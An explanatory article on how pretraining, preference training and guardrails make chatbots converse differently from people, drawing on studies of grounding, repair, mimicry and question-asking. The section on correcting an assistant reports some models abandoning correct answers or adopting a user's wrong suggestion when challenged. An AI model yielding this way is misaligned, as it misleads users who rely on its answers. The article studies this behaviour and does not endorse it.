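# How Training and Guardrails Make Chatbots Converse Differently from People

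## How chatbots are trained and how people converse

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers first train the model on a vast body of writing, then retrain it in several stages to act as an assistant. The resulting chatbot writes fluently but converses differently from people in how often it asks questions, how readily it agrees, how it corrects mistakes, when it refuses and which phrases it favours. Researchers disagree about which part of the training produces these differences.

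### From base model to chatbot

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) includes an online emotional-support chat in which a user says that friends are upset about the user leaving a job. The human supporter answered, "Ah, that can be awkward. Are you happy about the new position?" The researchers gave the same conversation to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. It offered a sentence of sympathy and then reassurance, without asking about the job.

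Every chatbot starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next piece of text. Most of that text comes from the web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that web pages make up 85.3% of Dolma, an open training collection of three trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A base model that receives the message about the job continues the text. It might add the writer's next sentence, a stranger's comment under a forum post, or the rest of a short story in which somebody speaks the line. Some of these continuations would sound very human, but the user may never get an answer, because the training favours whatever text is likely to come next, whoever is speaking.

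Post-training is everything developers then do to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example dialogues that show how the assistant should reply. The model now replies to the user's message, and it can also pick up conversational habits from the examples. If the assistants in the examples asked questions before giving advice, the model would learn to do the same. Shaikh and colleagues found that the assistant's answers contained a question of any kind in only 11.83% of samples from UltraChat, a public collection of example dialogues.

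Preference training goes further, because it trains the model on which of two passable replies is better. A rater compares two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Here one reply might ask whether the user is happy about the new position, while the other says that mixed feelings are normal and lists four ways to stay in touch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use a large set of these preferences to train a reward model, which scores replies as the raters would, and then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot to make the marked reply more likely relative to the other one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a shift from human raters towards AI judges, which have their own biases, including one towards longer answers.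 If human or AI raters tend to pick the reply with the four suggestions, the chatbot will ask about the new position less often.

Guardrails are the rules and mechanisms that restrict what a chatbot may reply. They can be implemented through training, the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message) or a separate filter. The message about the job probably wouldn't trigger any of them on a general chatbot. A company's helpdesk bot might be instructed to avoid personal matters, in which case it would politely deflect. If the message hinted at self-harm, almost any chatbot could refer the user to a crisis line.

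### The objective of preference training

The standard objective weighs reward against distance from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a form of it that amounts to this: for each prompt x, choose π to maximize

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, y is a possible reply, and r(x, y) is the reward, or score, for that reply. The model in training gives reply y the probability π(y | x), and the average runs over replies drawn with those probabilities. The starting model gives the same reply the probability π_base(y | x). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the starting ones. It is the average of log(π / π_base) over the new model's replies, and it equals zero when nothing has changed. The strength of optimization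 is β. A larger β reduces the penalty for drift, so training pushes the model harder toward high-reward replies.

Despite its subscript, π_base often refers to a model that has already gone through SFT. Shapira and colleagues divide the penalty by β, but some authors, including Song, multiply it by β, so a large β in their formulas means weak optimization.

The problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same replies, so they combine into −(1/β) times the average of log(π / (π_base × exp(β × r))). Apart from a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, and it reaches its minimum when π matches the expression below the line:

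π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here, exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies add up to one. The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward).

As an invented example, suppose that before preference training the model asks about the new position with probability 0.6 and otherwise offers the four suggestions, and that the suggestions score one point higher. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to learn rewards from comparisons, sets the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))), so with a one-point gap raters prefer the suggestions 73% of the time. With β = 1, training lowers the probability of the question from 0.6 to 0.36. With β = 3, it falls to 0.07, although raters preferred the question in 27% of comparisons.

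The formula also implies that, in the ideal case, preference training only reweights replies the starting model could already produce. A reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and two replies with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities. Real training only approximates this, though Shapira and colleagues expect a close match when a standard algorithm runs nearly to completion on a flexible enough model. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on requests for code may change how the model responds to a sad message.

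### What people do when they talk

Much of what researchers know about ordinary talk comes from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded conversations. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson reduced turn-taking to a few rules, which apply at every point where the current turn could be complete. If the speaker has picked someone to go next, for instance by asking them a question, that person should speak. Otherwise whoever starts first gets the turn, and if nobody starts, the speaker may continue. No one fixes the order or the length of turns in advance. In *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, Levinson and Torreira (2015) put the typical gap between turns at around 200 milliseconds, although a speaker needs 600 or more to get a word ready. Listeners must therefore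 begin to plan a reply while the other person is still talking.

Very little of this carries over to a text chat. The user sends a message, the model writes one reply and stops, and ordinarily the user doesn't interrupt after the first sentence to say "no, I meant my other friends". Replies still vary in length, though, and a long one builds a great deal on a message that the user has had no chance to explain.

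People usually check that they have been understood before they treat what they said as shared knowledge. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, imagine Ann telling Bob "She's leaving", by which she means that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear, or may think of Diane, or may suppose that Connie is leaving her husband. So saying it is not enough to add it to their common ground, the things they know they both know and accept. Clark and Schaefer argue that the two must first reach a shared belief that Bob has understood well enough for current purposes. Ann presents an utterance, and Bob accepts it by giving some evidence that he has understood. In roughly increasing order of strength, he can keep paying attention, start a relevant next turn, say "uh huh", paraphrase, or repeat her words exactly. Ann should need more evidence when the matter is harder.

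The message about the job leaves open whether the user wants to go, whether the friends are also colleagues, and whether they are angry or only sad. A grounding act is a turn that builds or checks common ground, and Shaikh and colleagues count three kinds. A clarifying question concerns what the speaker has already said ("Upset with you, or just sad?"). A follow-up question takes that as understood and asks for more, as the human supporter's did. An acknowledgement ("I see") explicitly signals understanding. They suggest telling the two kinds of question apart by putting "O.K." in front, which sounds awkward before a clarifying question and natural before a follow-up.

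Their definition of acknowledgement covers only turns that do nothing else, so a chatbot reply that opens with "I can understand why" and goes on to give advice does not count. This narrow definition will lower the count for any speaker who writes long turns. In Clark and Schaefer's account, an apt answer is also evidence of understanding. Leaving out a grounding act is a problem only if there was something the chatbot needed to check.

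When understanding fails, people use repair, which means signaling and fixing trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages and found that a listener started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Listeners used the same basic methods in all 12 languages: an open signal such as "Huh?", a question about one part of what was said, such as "Who?", or a guess for the speaker to confirm, such as "she had a boy?". They tended to choose the most specific method they could, which saves the other person work.

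Conversational repair may work differently in writing than in face-to-face talk. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that users of the discussion site commonly start repairs but often leave them uncompleted. Expecting a text chatbot to meet the standard of face-to-face talk therefore means expecting more than people manage on parts of the web.

Speakers also reuse each other's words, grammar and ideas. Linguists call this alignment, but the term here is "mimicry" because "alignment" has another meaning in AI research. Some mimicry directly helps people understand each other. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a speaker gives the book number "F six two" and the listener repeats it. Dingemanse and colleagues found that 48.3% of the turns that started a repair repeated all or part of what the other person had just said.

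People express disagreement differently from agreement. *Multimodal Assemblies for Prefacing a Dispreferred Response* describes how people tend to accept an invitation at once but delay a refusal and soften it with "uhm", "well" and hedges. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more are associated with such unwelcome replies. Analysts call the cooperative reply "preferred" and the other "dispreferred", referring to the usual shape of the exchange rather than a rater's choice between two texts. In a text chat, users can't infer reluctance from a pause, and a model can soften its disagreement only through wording.

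### Three ways to look for a cause

The most direct comparison puts a model's turn beside a human's in the same context. Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections (emotional support, language teaching and persuasion), cut each one off before a turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, and had GPT-3.5 write that turn. They then compared how often the model and the humans used grounding acts, and whether they used them in the same places. Since both had the same history, the topic and the other speaker cannot account for a gap. The model's training might explain it, but so might the instruction to play a therapist. The history also contains the human's earlier turns instead of the model's, so the method misses any effects that build up when a model continues from its own replies. People don't agree perfectly on where to ask either. When Shaikh and colleagues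 compared humans with humans on the support chats, agreement averaged about 0.375 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Researchers test whether post-training matters by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured the probability each model assigned to the answers people gave, and the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. However, predicting someone's key presses in a word test is quite different from talking like them. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing language in use in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They gave both versions the opening of a human-written text, such as a news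 article or a college essay, and compared the two continuations with the original, keeping the lengths within 20%. They also excluded base-model text that had broken down into gibberish or repetition, so their base model looks better than it would have without this screening.

Any difference between a base model and its post-trained version must come from something in post-training. But post-training may include SFT, preference training, practice on reasoning problems and trained-in guardrails, and comparing the two versions cannot show which of these caused the difference. Conversation is especially hard to compare, because a base model needs a prompt to take part in a dialogue at all, and that prompt affects how it talks.

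The strongest evidence about a cause comes from changing one training stage and keeping the rest fixed. Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, with three passes of SFT on UltraChat, then three passes of DPO on a preference collection called UltraFeedback. They saved ten versions during each stage and ran the support conversations again with each version. Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during SFT and fell as DPO went on. The model family and the test conversations stayed the same, so the additional DPO is the most likely cause of the drop in this run. But the drop could come from the DPO method or from the UltraFeedback data, in which the preferred replies contain fewer questions than the rejected ones. Separating the two would require running DPO on preferences that favour questions. A result from a small 2023 model also may not hold for large commercial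 models, whose developers seldom let outsiders change a training stage and test the effect.

There are three competing explanations for the results of such studies, and the formula for π_new shows roughly where each places the cause. The first is training on human preferences: raters reward a certain kind of reply, which raises its r, and optimization at strength β multiplies the effect. The second is the choice of training text, from web pages to SFT dialogues, which fixes π_base before raters compare any replies. Supporters of this explanation can point to early chatbots that developers trained on human dialogue. The third is guardrails, which rule out or reshape replies that the model would otherwise give. Guardrails can overlap with the other two causes, since developers may write a restriction into the example dialogues or the raters' instructions, and it then acts through π_base or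 r.

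## What has been measured when chatbot talk is compared with human talk

Most researchers who compare chatbot talk with human talk ask a model to play a person, such as a stranger on the telephone, a relative, a committee member, or a chatbot user, so that they can compare its words with a record of what people really said. But this tests something close to acting. A model may imitate a telephone caller badly and still talk sensibly as an assistant, or imitate one well and drop the imitation when a user asks it for help. There is less evidence about how chatbots talk in their ordinary role as assistants.

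### Simulated telephone calls

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) compared 200 human telephone calls with calls written by language models. The human calls were sampled from Switchboard, a collection of about 2,500 calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. The models wrote six sets of 200 calls, matched to the human calls on topic and on the speakers' age, gender and education. GPT-4 (2023) wrote two sets, Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) wrote two, and the smaller open models Vicuna and Wayfarer wrote one each. GPT-4 and Claude wrote one turn at a time, with the call so far in the prompt. Vicuna and Wayfarer failed to follow that procedure and wrote whole calls at once.

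For four of the sets, the model was also prompted to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" to make the call sound natural. Mayor and colleagues call these coordination markers, because speakers use them to show each other where they are in the conversation. "Oh" usually signals that the speaker has just learned something, and "uh-huh" that the other person should continue.

| Who produced the calls | Told to use markers | Words per turn | Similarity of meaning, early → late | Similarity of grammar, early → late | "Oh" per 100 words | "Uh-huh" per 100 words |
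|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Switchboard) | – | 14.0 | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4, first set | no | 52.7 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, second set | yes | 56.4 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Claude, first set | no | 83.6 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Claude, second set | yes | 78.3 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
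| Vicuna | yes | 16.7 | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Wayfarer | yes | 19.1 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The similarity columns measure mimicry. Mayor and colleagues compared each turn with the next over ten pairs of turns, and "early" and "late" are the averages for the first and last five pairs. The simulated callers in the GPT-4 and Claude sets resembled each other much more than the human callers did, and grew more alike as the call went on. Reuse of individual words differed less, at 0.03 for people and 0.03 to 0.08 for the models in the early pairs.

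Longer turns may explain part of this gap. Two fifty-word turns about cooking are more likely to overlap than two short remarks, and the regressions did not adjust for length. Vicuna and Wayfarer, whose turns were nearly as short as people's, also had nearly human mimicry scores. But length doesn't explain the stock phrases. In the first GPT-4 set, 24% of all turns opened with "absolutely", and another 7.5% used "I couldn't agree more".

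The instruction to use markers changed how often they appeared but did not make their use humanlike. Claude began 77% of its turns with "oh" in the second set. When "uh-huh" appeared, it often began a full turn, whereas people commonly say it on its own and let the other speaker continue.

The simulated calls also began and ended differently from the human ones. People asked "how are you" in fewer than 30% of openings, while the models did so in nearly all of them. In the sets where the prompt asked for pleasantries, the models said "nice to meet you" in more than 80% of openings, against 23% for people, so the prompt explains some of the excess. The social setting also differed, since the Switchboard callers were Texas Instruments employees and some discovered that they knew each other. Of the human closings, 83% contained "okay" or "all right", which helps both sides agree that they are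 finished. The simulated closings almost never contained either phrase, and some simulated callers made appointments to talk again.

Readers told real conversations from simulated ones only in longer excerpts. Mayor and colleagues showed 741 people a four-turn snippet each and asked whether humans or bots had produced it. Readers judged 44% of the real snippets and 38% of the simulated ones to be human, a difference that could easily be chance. Another 340 people read excerpts of at least 400 words, with a bonus of one pound for a correct answer. They judged the real excerpts to be human 64% of the time and the simulated ones 29% of the time. The real long excerpts came from only five Switchboard calls, so the 64% could change with a different sample. Among the simulated long excerpts, readers most often took those in Claude's first set for human, at 48%.

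Exaggerated echoing also appears when ChatGPT writes Chinese conversations between relatives. Tantucci and Sparvoli's *AI, be less 'stereotypical'* compares telephone calls between Chinese family members with calls ChatGPT wrote from the speakers' demographics and circumstances. It looks mainly at how speakers reuse the other person's expressions, rework them creatively and acknowledge the other person's point. In an article on the technology site Stuff, Tantucci illustrates reuse with a speaker who hears "You never call me" and replies "You are the one who never calls". Across 240 calls, ChatGPT's speakers often echoed and acknowledged each other more than the relatives did, but with a narrower vocabulary.

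ChatGPT's simulated parents gave advice such as "Take care of your health". A real mother in the recordings asked her daughter, "Why in the world are you juggling two jobs?", leaving the daughter to infer that her mother was worried. But the real mother knew about the two jobs, and any writer working from a short description of a family may only be able to give general advice. ChatGPT's narrow vocabulary is therefore better evidence of a difference than its lack of detail.

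### Meetings without friction

Human conversation often goes wrong. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCoEval, a test built around ten ways this happens, including misunderstandings, interruptions, needless repetition and evasive answers. The researchers took 300 passages from business, academic and government meetings and from debates. For each passage, they gave a model a summary of the earlier discussion and the previous 30 turns, and had it write the next 30 turns for all the speakers. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then counted the ten behaviors in the human and simulated versions.

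In an average stretch of 30 turns, people left their intent unclear 1.35 times, failed to answer a question 1.24 times, interrupted 0.39 times and misunderstood each other 0.27 times. GPT-4.1, writing one turn at a time, averaged 0.00 on all four. But it gave redundant information more often than people did (1.46 times against 0.38) and repeated itself more often (1.07 against 0.71). It could also be less agreeable than people. In a set of Oxford-style debates, its speakers kept rejecting others' positions against the evidence or the consensus 1.40 times per passage, compared with 0.34 for the human debaters.

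The figures for human talk depend on o4-mini's labels, which are fallible. Five annotators went through 1,080 turns and marked, on average, 33.4 interruptions and 9.8 unclear turns, while o4-mini marked 12 and 42. The annotators hardly agreed with one another about misunderstandings, with a correlation of 0.001. The researchers had also used o4-mini to remove fillers, repetitions and similar features of speech from the business and academic transcripts, which may be why it found no interruptions in either set. Real meetings probably contain more interruptions than the published average, so the true gap in interruptions between chatbots and people is likely wider.

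When the prompt listed the ten behaviors and told the models to match their frequency in the earlier turns, the models produced them too often. On a ten-point scale, o4-mini rated the consistency of the human passages at 5.2. It rated GPT-4.1's passages at 8.2 with the ordinary prompt and 1.3 with the list. In one academic meeting that GPT-5.1 wrote with the list, a professor had to tell one student after another that the plan did not involve changing a particular set of numbers. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on human meetings and debates brought its consistency score to 5.3, close to the human score, but its speakers repeated themselves 3.76 times per passage.

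Under the ordinary prompt, newer models came no closer to people on this scale. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released seven months after GPT-4.1, scored 9.2, and Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, scored 9.8. With the list in its prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 4.6, close to the human 5.2, but Kamoi and colleagues found that its speakers misunderstood each other unnaturally often. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people*, Bietti predicts that better models will most likely narrow the gap with human conversation, although key differences will probably remain. Under the ordinary prompt, however, the gap grew between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, perhaps because developers who want a more coherent assistant have little reason to preserve its ability to imitate muddled meetings.

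### Models in the role of the user

Developers also use models to play the user, because it is cheaper than recruiting people. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. They showed a model the user's first message and the chatbot's reply, and asked it either to write the user's next message or to indicate that the user would end the conversation. The main comparison covered nine open models, mostly from 2024, with 46 prompts and 2,000 English conversations. Three of the models then repeated the task on 100,000 conversations.

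The researchers compared the real and simulated messages on 21 measures, including length, politeness, grammar and meaning. Most of the comparisons were correlations, which measure, for example, whether the model wrote longer or ruder messages where the real users did, and all were low. Twelve of the researchers also tried the task themselves, writing or judging 1,273 turns. They matched the real users no better than the models did, except in grammar. Much of the poor match is therefore due to how hard it is to guess what a stranger will type next.

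The models were worse than people at ending a conversation. In 1,239 of the 2,000 conversations, the real user left after the first reply. The models carried on 87.1% to 98.6% of the time. Ivey and colleagues scored predictions of an ending with F1, which combines the share of real endings that a model caught with the share of its predicted endings that were right. A perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the human imitators 0.60, and a coin toss 0.55. The imitators could barely predict when a particular user would leave, but they knew that users often leave.

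Two larger proprietary models did not do significantly better overall, and neither did the base versions of three of the open models. More context didn't help either, as the match was no closer at the eleventh turn than at the third. Results in Chinese and Russian were broadly similar to those in English. The simulated messages were closest to the real ones when the user wrote as chatbots tend to, at length, politely and with few typing errors. A developer who tests a chatbot on simulated users will therefore see too few who are curt, rude or careless.

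Kamoi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 25 longer chatbot conversations. The real users persisted in a disagreement an average of 0.92 times per passage and misunderstood something 0.48 times. When GPT-4.1 played the user, it persisted in a disagreement 0.20 times per passage and never misunderstood anything.

### Correcting an assistant

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, studied repair with the models in their ordinary role. They used 2,511 arithmetic word problems with a clear answer and 2,600 that cannot be solved. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Microsoft's Phi-4, the small Mistral 7B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. After each answer, a scripted user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of that specific answer, or asked "Shouldn't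 it be 36?". The researchers picked 36 because it was never correct.

In one of the unsolvable problems, the user says that Faye is placing pencils and crayons into 16 rows, with −6 crayons and −21 pencils in each, and asks how many crayons she has. GPT-4o says the negative numbers suggest an error in the problem, but it treats them as positive and answers 96 without asking the user about them. The scripted user then asks, "Are you sure?" A good reply would withdraw the 96 and explain that the problem makes no sense as written.

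When GPT-4o had answered an unsolvable problem wrongly, it repeated the wrong answer in 73.1% to 76.7% of cases, depending on how the user challenged it, and corrected itself in roughly 5% to 10%. DeepSeek's model corrected itself more often, in 45.3% to 52.4% of cases across the unsolvable problems. In one exchange it also mentioned the difficulty and gave a number anyway, but it corrected the answer once the user questioned it.

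Some models abandoned correct answers when challenged. On the solvable problems, GPT-4o, Claude and Phi-4 kept at least 97% of their correct answers under every kind of challenge. DeepSeek's model kept only 56.6% after the user asked "Are you sure?", and Mistral kept 63.1% after the user suggested 36 as the answer. These two models may have lost even more correct answers, because an appendix lists their overall accuracy after the challenge as 37% and 40%, lower than the retention rates imply.

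Claude resisted the user's suggestions on solvable problems but often adopted them on unsolvable ones. When the user suggested 36, Claude gave that answer for 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems. GPT-4o gave 36 about as often whether or not the user had suggested it. This resistance to suggestions kept GPT-4o from adopting a bad answer, but also from correcting its own mistakes.

The models rarely started a repair themselves. They declined to answer between 18% (DeepSeek) and 45% (Phi-4) of the unsolvable problems. Some of their wrong answers did mention the trouble. The estimated share ranged from 42.2% for Phi-4 to 69.7% for Claude, based on a simple classifier that was right about three times in four. The prompt included an instruction to put a final answer in a box, which may have encouraged the models to produce one.

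The scripted user never proposed a correct answer, so these results show how models respond to doubt and to bad advice, but not how readily they accept a good correction. Lachenmaier and colleagues also had no human group, and people told to solve a page of sums may well push on past a misprint too. The comparison does show that chatbots differ greatly from one another, even when they receive the same words in the same role.

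Real users don't always challenge an answer as the script does. The University of Georgia's *Why ChatGPT still can't hold a conversation* describes research on chats in which people shift between treating ChatGPT as a conversational partner and as a tool. One user greets it with "Hey" and makes a request, then reads the reply and resends almost the entire prompt with a change. Repeating a request this way would be a strange way to clear up a misunderstanding with a person, but it makes sense when operating a machine.

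### Too many questions or too few

All six sets of calls in the study by Mayor and colleagues contained significantly more questions than the human calls. In *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction*, Maitra, French and von der Wense (2025) report the same excess in a different test on Switchboard. They gave two models from 2023, Llama 2 13B-chat and Mistral 7B-Instruct, thirty lines of a call and had each write the next line. A classifier then labeled every line with its dialogue act, or function in the conversation. Yes–no questions made up 18.47% of the human lines, 27.24% of Llama 2's and 29.41% of Mistral's. The models also stated opinions more often, in 36.37% and 35.29% of their lines respectively, compared with 23.52% for people.

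These percentages may rest on very few lines. Maitra and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,000 transcripts, but their four shares for Llama 2 almost exactly match 4, 8, 6 and 3 lines out of 22, and those for Mistral fit a total of 17. They also conclude that the models produce too few backchannels (brief signals such as "uh-huh"), but their own table gives 11.76% for people and 13.63% and 11.76% for the models. The excess of questions is more believable because Mayor and colleagues also found it, using other models and much more text.

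Shaikh and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-3.5, playing a supporter, teacher or persuader, asked fewer clarifying and follow-up questions than people do in those roles. Maitra and colleagues regard the two findings as complementary, and the difference in tasks makes that plausible. A Switchboard caller chats with a stranger and spends much of the call telling things or listening, whereas someone who offers emotional support has to find out what is wrong. A model that asked questions at the same rate in both settings could easily ask more than people do in the first and fewer than they do in the second.

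The model's role also affects what it can do with a turn. As a caller, it must keep up a conversation with no set topic, and asking a question is an easy way to hand the turn to the other person. Mayor and colleagues noticed their models using questions repetitively in this way. As a supporter, the model has a problem to address and can fill its turn with advice.

The two counts also cover different questions. Maitra and colleagues counted all yes–no questions, while Shaikh and colleagues counted only clarifying and follow-up questions. A caller who ends every turn with "Do you like cooking too?" raises the first count without checking that they have understood the other person.

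Lachenmaier and colleagues cite work by Madge, Purver and Poesio in which models asked more clarifying questions than people did, and a study by Chen and colleagues in which models asked more and more of them as the conversation went on. They note that people weigh the effort a question takes and usually give up on a repair after one or two turns. An explanation of how chatbots converse therefore has to cover why they ask questions at the wrong moment as well as why they fail to ask them.

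## The view that rewarding preferred replies causes the differences

Preference training could explain why chatbots ask too few questions, because raters usually judge one reply at a time. In the example of the message about leaving a job, the question about the new position is useful only if the user answers it and the chatbot uses the answer well. The rater sees neither, but can judge the four suggestions immediately. Raters would score a bare "I see" even lower than the question, because it hardly looks like a reply next to a full answer.

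In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer this explanation as speculation. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini were asked about football, which means different sports to different people, and each assumed one meaning and answered. The researchers then changed what the preference labels measured. Simulated users replied to a clarifying question, received a final answer, and favored the question if that answer was the one they wanted. Three small models trained on these labels scored 4–5% higher on F1, which measured how well their answers matched the ones users intended, than the same models trained on ordinary single-reply labels. So the usual way of labeling does lead to less accurate answers when a request is ambiguous. But the experiment covered only short factual questions, and it doesn't show that preference training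 made chatbots ask fewer questions than before.

### The grounding gap

The main evidence on that point comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, in which Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write turns in place of human supporters, teachers and persuaders. GPT-4 labeled each human and generated turn as a follow-up question, an acknowledgement, a clarifying question or none of these. Its labels were fairly accurate on a hand-labeled sample, with an average F1 of 0.89. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each act.

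| Setting | Follow-ups: people | Follow-ups: GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgements: people | Acknowledgements: GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions: people | Clarifying questions: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Language teaching | 12.0 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than human turns to contain a grounding act. This is the mean of three shortfalls they report separately: 64.3% for follow-ups, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifying questions. The average weights clarifying questions, which even people seldom asked, as heavily as follow-ups. It also obscures the result in teaching chats, where GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups almost as often as the teachers did. For follow-ups, the rates in the table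 imply an average shortfall of only about 48%, mostly in emotional support and persuasion.

GPT-3.5 also used grounding acts in different places than the humans did. On the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with them averaged 0.11 for follow-ups, 0.11 for acknowledgements and almost exactly 0 for clarifying questions. Even in the teaching chats, where it asked follow-ups at nearly the human rate, agreement on where to ask them was only 0.17. In one of these chats, a student wrote about being the leader of the class, something like a president or mayor. The teacher checked by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated the student and remarked on the responsibility.

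One of the researchers read 160 turns in which a human supporter had used a grounding act and the model had not. The model had left out an empathetic acknowledgement in 44% of them, a follow-up question in 39%, and a clarifying question in 17%. The 44% figure depends heavily on the narrow definition of acknowledgement, which excludes a sympathetic opening followed by advice. The missing follow-up questions are harder to attribute to a definition.

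A comparison with other OpenAI models first suggested that training was responsible. An "instruct" version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained by an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of support turns, about as often as people. The chat version asked them in 10.8% and GPT-4 in 12.3%. Something in the newer training apparently made the models ask fewer questions, but outsiders could not tell what.

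### What more preference training did

Shaikh and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B. The model's agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during SFT but fell during DPO on the UltraFeedback preferences. The correlation between the amount of DPO and agreement averaged −0.79, where −1 would mean a fall along a perfectly straight line. It was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

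The researchers started DPO from whichever of the ten saved SFT versions had the highest agreement. Choosing the best of ten noisy scores makes a later drop likely even if DPO has no effect. But this selection effect would mostly produce one drop near the start, while correlations this strong suggest that agreement kept falling throughout training.

Agreement fell, but Mistral used more grounding acts in total after DPO than after SFT. Follow-ups fell from 20.0% of turns to 16.0%, with overlapping margins of error. Acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, well above the human 12.9%, and clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes a reduction in grounding acts. The experiment gives stronger support to the claim that preference training misplaced these acts than to the claim that it removed them.

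UltraFeedback is also a synthetic collection, so the result is weak evidence of what human raters prefer. Shaikh and colleagues therefore tested Archangel, a set of Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on several collections of human preferences. This time both measures fell. After RLHF, the rate of grounding acts was 7.0% lower and agreement was 39.0% lower; after DPO, they were 12.1% and 42.5% lower. But these models were also small, and the tests used only the support chats.

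The preferences in UltraFeedback are slightly against questions, which appear in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. If questions occur independently in the two replies of a pair, the reply without a question wins about 58% of the pairs in which only one reply has a question. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.34. With β = 3, preference training would cut a question rate of 20% to about 8%. The calculation is idealized, since the replies with questions may have lost for other reasons, but it shows how a slight preference in the data could produce a large change in behavior.

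The Mistral experiment didn't test DPO on preferences that favor questions, but *It Depends* (2025) comes close to doing so. It describes DPO on roughly 1,400 examples about ambiguous references, some of which had a clarifying reply as the preferred one. The trained model's replies shifted towards clarifying and hedging in all five languages tested, so much that the researchers recommend adding more examples of direct answers. Whether DPO suppresses or encourages questions evidently depends on the preferences used, as this view would predict.

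Shaikh and colleagues also tried to close the gap without training, by telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when necessary, keep the conversation going with follow-ups, and show empathy through acknowledgements. Follow-ups in the support chats rose from 10.8% of turns to 42.3%, about one and a half times the human supporters' rate. The model's agreement with humans on where to ask them rose from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between two humans. The researchers describe the gains in agreement as minimal. That seems harsh for follow-ups but fair for the other two acts, because agreement on acknowledgements rose only from 0.03 to 0.05 and agreement on clarifying questions fell slightly below chance.

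So GPT-3.5 could produce the questions but mainly had trouble with when to ask them. This fits the formula for π_new, in which training makes a reply less likely but still possible. Extra questions can also do harm. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that users who answer a clarifying question may feel better understood and so check the final answer less, even when it contains errors.

### Grounding in real conversations

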